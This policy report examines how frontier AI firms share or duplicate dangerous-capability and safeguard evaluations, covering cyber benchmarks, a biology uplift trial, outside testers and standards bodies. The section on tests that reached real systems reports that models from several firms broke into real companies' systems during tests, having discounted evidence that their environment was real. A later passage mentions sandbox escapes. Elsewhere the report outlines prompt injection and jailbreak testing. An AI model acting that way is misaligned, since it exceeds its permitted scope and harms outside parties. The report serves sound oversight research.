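The six firms seem to share few cybersecurity tests. Seven of the nine benchmarks are listed for only one firm each. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta all cite Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cite SWE-bench Verified. Only six of the 15 possible pairs of firms have a benchmark in common.

The firms cite different benchmarks, but several of these measure similar skills, so the firms are not dividing the work among themselves. OpenAI cites CVE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. Anthropic cites CyberGym, which also tests agents on real vulnerabilities. Amazon cites CyberMetric and Microsoft cites SecBench, both of which the Forum classifies as knowledge benchmarks. Nothing in the table indicates that any firm used another's result in place of its own test.

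The Forum calls the table non-comprehensive, so a firm may use a benchmark without being listed beside it. A benchmark's age may also partly explain how many firms use it. The three benchmarks from 2025 each have one listed user, while the two with more than one are both from 2024. Firms need time to notice a new test and set it up, so more firms may adopt some of the newer benchmarks without any agreement to do so.

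The overlap on SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence of shared cybersecurity testing than it looks, because the benchmark measures software repair. A model is given a description of a real fault in an open-source program and must write a working fix. The Forum lists it among "offensive cyber benchmarks", but Meserole described it in his testimony as a software engineering benchmark. The skills are related, since a model that can repair unfamiliar code is better able to find its weaknesses. But developers would probably run this test anyway to show customers how well their models write software. If SWE-bench Verified is excluded, only three pairs of firms share a benchmark, and in each case it is Cybench.

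Two of OpenAI's rivals use SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released. Meta's CyberSecEval 4 is also public, but the Forum lists only Meta as citing it. Publishing a test saves other firms the work of building one, but it doesn't commit them to using it or oblige the publisher to keep it up to date.

### Capture-the-flag exercises at five firms

The firms look much more alike when compared by method. Eleven of the 44 appendix entries have a member firm as the author. The table below counts the methods the Forum gives for those eleven, treating all kinds of benchmark as one method. Many entries have more than one method.

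| Member | Entries | Capture-the-flag | Cyber ranges | Benchmarks | Red-teaming | Controlled trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Amazon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the eleven entries include a capture-the-flag exercise, and each of the five members listed has at least one such entry. Microsoft has no entry, but it may still run such exercises. The count also leaves out papers that employees published under their own names, such as Meta's earlier CyberSecEval papers.

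Two firms can use the same method with different challenges. Google's researchers wrote 50 new challenges covering different phases of an attack, while three other members cite the public Cybench set.

Controlled trials are much rarer, and the only member entry with one is Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. The Forum does not record any other member relying on Meta's trial, and a study of a 2024 model would be of little use to them now. In these documents, five firms used the same easily automated method, but four of them did not report a controlled trial, which would have been the most useful kind of test to share.

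### Tests in use in late 2026

Anthropic has changed its tests since February. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, it reported five capability tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and two new ones, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. None of them is in the Forum's table. In September, Anthropic named all of these except CyScenarioBench when it summarised the results for Mythos 5.1.

Most of these tests appear to focus on finding and exploiting software flaws, which the Forum treats as a single skill. Measuring the two separately can be useful. In Anthropic's results, Opus 5 was better than earlier models at finding flaws but still far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A combined score would hide this difference. It matters when a firm decides what safeguards a model needs, because a defender can fix a flaw once it is found, while an attacker has to exploit it.

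Google's recent tests have a similar focus. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that the model scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro and that, according to Google, it beat rival models on vulnerability benchmarks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on cyber threat models, elicitation, outside testing and whether Argon has reached Google's threshold. Google tests Argon's cybersecurity safeguards separately.

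In September, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which is above "High". OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 has headings for tests of both "High" and "Critical" capabilities in biology, but only for "Critical" ones in cybersecurity. The company has presumably stopped testing whether its strongest models reach "High" in cybersecurity because it already knows that they do.

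The security company Irregular also tested Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. OpenAI's description of "Critical" refers to "many well-protected systems". Both findings could be right, because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. Another firm would need to know exactly how well Irregular's targets were defended before applying the result to its own threshold.

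The table below compares the benchmarks the Forum listed in February with tests members or their outside testers reported between July and December. The rows for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft use only the February report and may be out of date, so a dash does not mean a firm has stopped testing.

| Member | Public benchmarks cited in the February report | Tests reported from July to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
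| Amazon | CTIBench, Cybench, CyberMetric, SECURE | – |
| Anthropic | CyberGym, Cybench, SWE-bench Verified | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench; cyber ranges run by the AI Security Institute |
| Google | SWE-bench Verified | SEC-bench Pro; tests of cyber safeguards; outside testing |
| Meta | CyberSecEval 4, Cybench | – |
| Microsoft | SecBench | – |
| OpenAI | CVE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified | Irregular's FrontierCyber and shorter challenges; a cyber range run by the AI Security Institute; fixed sets of jailbreak prompts; ExploitGym problems in an alignment test |

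Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also give approved security professionals fuller access to their models' cyber abilities than they give the public. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), security organisations can apply to use Mythos, which has lighter safeguards than Fable. A test of Fable's safeguards therefore can't show what an approved user could get from Mythos. Each firm has to test both kinds of access, which adds to the work it might want to share.

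### Saturated and retired tests

Cybench can no longer measure progress among the strongest models. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model solved every puzzle it attempted. Cybench has 40 puzzles from four competitions, but Anthropic ran only 35 because of limits in its infrastructure. The model's score on all 40 could have been as low as 87.5%, so a firm that ran the full set could not directly compare its result with Anthropic's. By July, neither Cybench nor CyberGym was among the five capability tests that Anthropic reported for Opus 5.

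A test that is too easy for Anthropic's models may still be useful to another member. Amazon's entry in the appendix is for Nova 2.0 Lite, whose name suggests it is not the company's most powerful model. Firms whose models differ in strength need tests of different difficulty, which could explain some of the variety in the February table even if the firms made no agreement about which tests to run.

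SWE-bench Verified is also close to its ceiling. Meserole reported that the leading models scored around 80% at the beginning of 2026 and that Anthropic's Mythos later scored 93%.

Irregular's shorter challenges have had the same problem. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. The two models were almost equal on evasion, at 52% and 51%, so it was the only one of the three groups in which a later model could show much improvement. Even the AI Security Institute's newest range, Zero Energy, leaves little room for improvement, since Astra solved it in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

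The Forum expected tests of safeguards to stay useful for longer than tests of capability, but OpenAI retired two of its older tests of a related kind, for prompt injection, because recent models had saturated them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an AI agent that reads it. On another test, of whether users could override higher-priority instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks.

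OpenAI has a harder test in which automated attackers adapt their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it withholds harmful help on every attempt. If an attacker has 100 independent attempts, a model with a 1% chance of failing each one would pass about 37% of the time. Testers can give the attackers more attempts as models improve, so this kind of test should take longer to saturate.

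### Whether the firms' choices have converged

Members' choices have converged slightly since February, more in subject than in specific tests. Anthropic's newer tests and Google's SEC-bench Pro both concern software vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have each had models tested on the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges.

ExploitGym is the clearest example of a shared benchmark, but the two firms use it for different purposes. Anthropic uses it to measure capability. OpenAI gives Astra difficult ExploitGym problems and checks whether it declines to exploit a honeypot, a decoy target it should leave alone. A model could be very good at the problems and still fail OpenAI's test, so the firms' results would not be interchangeable even if both had tested the same model.

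Some of the same tests have also been run on rival models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics had described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Google's claim to have beaten its rivals also requires scores for their models.

It is too early to tell whether the Forum's classification affected these choices. Of the three firms with newer evidence, only Anthropic has its own list of named tests that is long enough to compare with the February table, and it had a good reason to replace Cybench even without the classification. OpenAI's models had also reached a higher threshold, which called for harder tests. Even if all six firms had switched to the same benchmarks in March, they could have been responding to the same new models or copying one another's system cards. The Forum did not recommend particular benchmarks,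 so its classification gave firms little reason to choose the same ones.

### Tests that reached real systems

Parallel testing also meant several firms could make similar mistakes. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

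Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Counting OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, four of the Forum's six members have had such incidents. OpenAI responded with strict new controls on training and evaluations.

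The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". In its September card, it cited greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

Some firms use the same testers. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for Anthropic (Anthropic, 2025) and Astra for OpenAI. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* gives success rates of 65% for Opus 4 and 52% for Sonnet 4 on one set of challenges. A shared supplier could explain why several firms had the same kind of failure, but these results don't connect Irregular with any of the incidents, and it didn't necessarily build the environments in which the two firms' own tests went wrong.

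What the firms should learn depends on whether they used the same faulty set-up. If they did, sharing it spread one mistake to several companies, which is a danger of dividing the work. If each firm built its own, they all did the same work and made the same mistake, and one carefully inspected environment might have been safer than several.

Each additional set-up is another chance for an error. Suppose six firms each have a 5% chance per year of accidentally connecting a test to the internet. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one firm makes one in a given year is about 26%. A single shared facility with the same 5% chance would be safer overall, but its advantage would shrink if the danger grew with the number of tests, because it would run all six firms' tests.

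Meta's and Google's incidents may have happened earlier and been discovered only when the firms checked their records, so the order of the announcements does not show that they failed to learn from Anthropic. Having several firms run similar tests did have one benefit. Models from different companies entered real systems, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to how one company trains its models.

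Firms have since developed their own tests of whether models stay within such limits, including OpenAI's honeypot exercise. According to Mowshowitz's outline, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 covers attempts to escape from sandboxes (isolated test environments) and a model's tendency to publish harmful content in public software registries. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the model was less prone to escape in controlled tests.

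Lessons about containment should be easier to share than most test results. A firm could tell its rivals how a test environment became connected to the internet without giving them access to an unreleased model or revealing the questions in a private benchmark. The members' voluntary information-sharing agreement of March 2025 might already cover such warnings.

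## Testing that is shared or done by outsiders

The member firms run many of their own tests, but they have also pooled money, staff and models. In the clearest example, the Forum said in June 2025 that it was funding a laboratory trial. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial that summer to find out whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work.

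### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no technical help with the work.

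The five tasks modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants learned to measure small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a virus and measured a quantity of RNA. The virus was AAV, a harmless virus that also features in Dyno's tests. The main measure was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

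| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The first P value means that, if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. The trial therefore found no evidence that models helped novices finish the workflow. But only nine people finished, so it could not rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it.

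The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and specialists and skilled forecasters surveyed separately predicted 12% and 27%. Given how few people in the internet group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There were smaller signs that the AI models helped. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. After seeing the results, they fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that people with AI models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval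 from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 most likely gave a modest benefit, and a very large one looks improbable.

The cell-growing result for regular attenders is the only statistically significant difference in success rates, and it is weaker evidence than its P value suggests. Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons. If the models had no effect on any of them, four independent tests would still produce at least one P value below 0.05 about 19% of the time. Excluding people who dropped out or missed sessions also removes some of random assignment's protection against bias.

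The models helped novices less than many experts had expected from the benchmark scores. They often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. However, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, so more practised users might have benefited more from the same models.

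In the Forum's scheme, this is a controlled trial that measures uplift, mostly in the "build" step of hazardous knowledge. It leaves out acquisition because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials. Hong and colleagues cite the Forum's May 2025 brief on thresholds when discussing the lack of agreement about what counts as meaningful uplift, but they do not cite the December 2024 classification.

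### Who paid for the trial and who can use it

The Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. Meserole and a representative of Sentinel Bio sat on the trial's advisory board, which advised on the design, considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

A finding of no significant effect suits companies that sell AI models, so the precautions against bias matter. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The team lowered the amount of virus required for success after the trial ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used the models.

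Hong and colleagues thank 15 employees, drawn from all six member firms, for help with the design or operations: four from Anthropic, three each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and one each from Meta and Amazon. The three firms that supplied the models presumably had to co-operate, because the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The study comes closer to joint testing than anything in the members' system cards.

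But participants in the trial could switch between the three suppliers' models whenever they liked, so the results don't show how much any one firm's model helped. To rely on those results, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would have to assume that their own models were no more helpful than the ones in the trial.

Firms could instead share a comparison group, which would give each firm its own result with fewer participants. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people per group. At that size, three firms running separate two-group trials would need 450 people, while one trial with three model groups and a shared comparison group would need 300. Because the researchers would recruit everyone at once, they could still assign people at random.

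Money is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. In a post for METR, one of the people who ran the trial puts its cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year and suggests that AI companies could pool contributions to pay for them. At the same price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million, or about $630,000 for each of the Forum's six members. The total would exceed the Forum's operating revenue for 2025.

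Staff and time are harder to find. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A developer often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so the METR post suggests using benchmarks for each release and periodic trials to check what the benchmarks mean. That works only if the developer can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, which it cannot do for a model that people have already downloaded.

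Hong and colleagues cite system cards and technical reports from five of the six members as evidence of how well models do on benchmarks. It is unclear whether any member has cited the trial or used it in place of its own uplift study. The newest models in the trial were already six months old when the result appeared in February 2026. A firm could reasonably use the result as a baseline for novices, but not as evidence that a model released in late 2026 is safe.

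### Grants for building tests

Firms can also share the cost of creating tests, which is the main purpose of the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) reports that more than $10 million has been allocated through the Fund. An earlier version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, among the Fund's philanthropic backers.

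An independent administrator, the Meridian Institute, managed the Fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, the Forum, which is the industry's own association, took over. The remaining money is reserved for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks, according to the current edition of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

The AI Safety Fund awarded its first round of grants in April 2024 to researchers it had approached about new ways of evaluating models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the grants fund only research on deployed models. This research cannot replace a firm's own tests of unreleased models, but it can produce tests that the firm later runs itself.

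The best example of a shared test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the Fund supported and Anthropic still runs. If six firms had each built a comparable test at METR's estimated price of $0.4 million, they would have spent $2.4 million in total.

The projects in the second round were more varied. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, reports 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, following calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The California Institute of Technology received a grant for a system to detect dangerous proteins that imitate natural ones. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, received one for tools that monitor agents for signs of scheming. Both projects could improve safety, but neither would directly spare a member from having to test what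 its model can do.

The Forum's classifications can't have had much influence on these calls. The Fund issued the calls in late 2024 and closed them in January 2025, so biology applicants had a few weeks at most to read the December brief. The cybersecurity classification appeared two months after the Forum announced the grants.

### What the information-sharing agreement covers

In principle, members could also divide the work by exchanging results. The agreement they signed in March 2025 covers vulnerabilities, threats and what the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* calls "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its protections, including jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying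 out a cyberattack.

A test result could fall under the third heading. For example, if OpenAI discovered that a model could do something newly dangerous in biology, it could warn the other five. Meserole told the House subcommittee that the Forum's private channel carries information about capabilities as well as vulnerabilities and threats.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members had shared the information that the agreement covers. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It does not mention the results of capability tests or any case in which one firm relied on another's result.

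The agreement is also better suited to sharing alarming results than reassuring ones. It gives firms a way to report dangers they have found, but a firm that wanted to skip a test would need to know that another firm had looked for a danger and not found it. Reports of danger are valuable because a warning from one firm can prompt five others to look, but they would increase testing at first.

Evaluation datasets are a more promising result of the exchange. The Forum used the agreement to develop datasets of dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. If all six members test their models on these prompts, they will have shared the work of writing them. The Forum planned to say more about the datasets later in 2026, but its list of publications included nothing further on them by the end of July. Some of the material may be too sensitive to publish.

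The Frontier Model Forum also plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company usually tells an authority about something that has already happened.

### Outside assessors and government institutes

An outside assessor can examine several rivals' models without the rivals seeing one another's. *Third-Party Assessments*, a technical report the Forum published in August 2025, covers outside testing and is the fourth of five in its series on implementing frameworks. The Forum requires members to support outside evaluations as a condition of joining. Neither that condition nor the report requires them to use the same assessor or accept the same assessor's findings.

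Government institutes were testing several firms' models before the Forum published its first classification. In December 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes published the results of their joint test of OpenAI's o1. They tested the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development, and compared it with earlier models, including some from Anthropic.

The public learned little from some of the other outside tests of that period. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, complained that the British institute had published results for five models without naming them. METR, Apollo Research and Gryphon had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but other researchers could not check the findings. Kaiyom and colleagues also cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers had used on leading models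 by March 2024. To address these problems, they ran five benchmarks on 24 models, but these mostly covered risks outside the Forum's classifications, such as fraud and harassment.

Evaluators now name the models they test more often. The AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, has published results for named models that it ran on its cyber ranges, including several from OpenAI. The institute runs the ranges with public money, and a firm whose model is tested on them doesn't have to build an equivalent network. But OpenAI also commissioned cyber tests from Irregular, and Anthropic runs many of its own.

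The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, the US government has pushed developers to submit models for testing a month before release. A month is long enough for many automated tests, but Active Site's trial took twice as long, not counting preparation.

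The Forum became a founding member of the American institute's consortium in February 2024, and it lists a September 2025 comment on a draft government standard for testing AI. These activities contribute to common methods, but the institutes choose their own tests. Both institutes had begun testing models before the Forum proposed any categories.

### Independent tests across many firms

Private organisations now run the same tests on far more models than the government institutes name in public. Gray Swan, a security company, writes its own benchmarks, runs them on new releases, and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks, one of which tests whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks seeking help with biological weapons. Its test of chemical safeguards gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a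 5.7% chance of failing within one attempt and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance. These numbers are much safer to compare than scores from two companies' own system cards, because one team ran the same benchmark on both models.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures safeguards by the cost of reliably defeating them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on two of four models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were defeated for less than $300 each, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up. The tests covered help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so lagging firms can learn from their competitors.

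On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, much as the Forum recommends. The index, presented in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own.

In the Forum's terms, all three organisations run safeguard evaluations. Outsiders can do this kind of test most easily on their own, because they need only the public product. Their results tend to arrive after release, when a firm can still strengthen its protections but has already made the release decision that its framework is supposed to govern.

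Outside testers also partly duplicate one another's work. Gray Swan and FAR.AI both try to jailbreak leading models into giving chemical and biological help. Some repetition is useful because a model may resist one team's attacks and fail against another's. But moving tests out of the companies does not by itself divide the work among testers.

A firm is also unlikely to stop testing its own safeguards because an outsider has published a score. The score shows how often the safeguards failed, but the engineers who repair them need to know which requests got through. If the outside tester keeps its requests private, the firm has to find the failures itself or arrange access to the details.

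### The jailbreak severity scale

The jailbreak rating scale that the Forum released in November 2026 closely resembles an earlier draft by Anthropic. Anthropic proposed its "Cyber Jailbreak Severity" scale in July, when it made Claude Fable 5 available again. It had been working on the scale with companies it calls its Glasswing partners, so that developers and governments could discuss the danger of a particular jailbreak in consistent terms.

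Anthropic's draft has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors first consider how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If it takes them no further, they rate it 0. Otherwise they add scores for how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. They may raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

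The Forum's four categories match these almost exactly, with slightly different names. The Forum did not mention the July draft in its announcement, but the resemblance seems unlikely to be a coincidence. Amazon and Google DeepMind said they had contributed to the Forum's version, and Anthropic thanked security experts across the member companies. One member's proposal had apparently become a joint project within about four months.

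Besides helping companies compare findings, the Forum now wants to help them decide which weaknesses to fix first. Without a common method, a team might work on a jailbreak that produces little of practical use before addressing a more dangerous one.

Firms may still find it hard to accept one another's ratings, because the first score depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but one that does so today would rate 0 because ordinary scanners already detect the flaw. A rating can therefore go out of date even if the model and the jailbreak stay the same. It may also be wrong for another firm's model, which might give a better or worse answer to the same prompt.

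The Forum's version would give firms a common way to describe known failures, but it does not organise the search for new ones.

### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that might organise some of the testing itself. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He wanted it to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft praised the proposal.

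Hassabis expected most of the money to come from the industry, since the body would need skilled staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details of the body's design still come from unnamed sources.

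The companies first wanted federal oversight. A draft White House order for a joint public-private body stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's September report. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

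李 describes four planned functions for the authority: supporting outside testing before release, writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents, working out how firms should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accrediting independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also run tests. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to supplement its evaluations, but the group had not settled how the two bodies would avoid overlapping.

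That decision affects how the work is divided more than the rest of the plan does. If the authority ran tests, it could build one cyber range or recruit one comparison group and use it for every participating firm. Firms would probably also find it easier to give unreleased models to the authority than to their rivals. If the authority only wrote standards and accredited auditors, each firm could still hire its own auditor to run much the same tests, and the main benefit would be that outsiders could compare the results.

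The Forum does not appear to have a formal role in the plan, although all three companies are members. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the organisers, and 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face assessment in the first round. The authority might later apply its standards to them if their models became capable enough. The authority would therefore start with half of the Forum's members, and if it shared tests, the other half would still have to arrange their own at first.

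Competitors distrust the plan for other reasons. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies deciding who writes them. Rules that require expensive tests could favour large firms, though sharing the tests might reduce the cost for smaller firms if they could join on fair terms. Someone who had worked with the Forum said that companies and politicians sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry without solving the problem.

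Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had not explained how the authority would enforce its standards. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have announced its opening, members or budget.

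## Why firms repeat one another's tests

A firm has to test its own model regardless of what its rivals have found, and even its own results soon go out of date. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, proposes light tests whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) doubles, and again after each later phase of training. It also proposes a full assessment before release and, with some exceptions, another every six months for the developer's most capable models.

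### What one firm can use from another

Tests, human baselines and methods are easier to share than results, but each leaves the receiving firm with some work.

| What a firm shares | What the other firm saves | What the other firm still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A finished test | Writing and checking the questions, or building the practice network | Run the test on its own model |
| A human baseline | Recruiting and testing people | Match the tasks, scoring and permitted resources |
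| A method | Some of the design work | Build a test and run it |
| A result | Some of the search for new dangers | Test its own model |

Firms can still disagree over a finished test because they have no standard way of eliciting a model's ability. They could share their prompts and tools along with the questions, but a set-up tuned for one firm's model may elicit less of another model's ability. Using the same set-up allows a fairer comparison between models. However, a firm deciding whether its model has crossed a threshold needs to tune the set-up for that model, because this gives a better estimate of the most the model can do.

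### What sharing would save

Suppose six firms each want to run the same kind of test on one model. The table gives invented costs for a test that is expensive to build but cheap to run, such as a benchmark, and for one that is cheap to build but expensive to run, such as red-teaming by experts.

| | Benchmark: $1 million to build, $100,000 per run | Red-teaming: $100,000 to design, $1 million per run |
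|---|---|---|
| Six firms each build and run a test | $6.6 million | $6.6 million |
| One firm builds it and all six run it | $1.6 million | $6.1 million |
| Saving | $5 million (76%) | $500,000 (8%) |

If a benchmark costs *B* to build and *R* to run, *n* firms spend *n*(*B* + *R*) when each builds its own and *B* + *nR* when they share one. Sharing saves them (*n* − 1)*B*, all of it on building. If each firm ran the benchmark on four models, the saving would still be $5 million, but it would fall to 60% of the total.

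Sharing also costs money. If the five other firms each spent $200,000 checking, adapting and securing the benchmark, the saving would shrink to $4 million. That is still worthwhile, but it is small for companies of this size, and they might well give it up to avoid a lawsuit or a leak.

### Legal duties to test

European law makes each provider responsible for testing its own models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. These duties have applied since August 2025. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but did not affect the enforcement of these duties. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission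 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Providers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. They must also gather "model-independent information", meaning data and research not tied to a specific model. A comparison group's scores would probably qualify, so firms could share them.

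Each signatory to the code must still evaluate its own model. It must match both the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model and the tools that ordinary users are expected to have. It must report the relevant results to the AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate, but this exemption refers to earlier assessments of the same model.

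The code comes closest to letting one model's results stand in for another's in its rules on "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer first chooses a reference model whose risks it has good reason to consider acceptable. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on light benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee a materially different risk scenario or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. If the new model qualifies, the developer can skip some duties, including independent outside evaluation.

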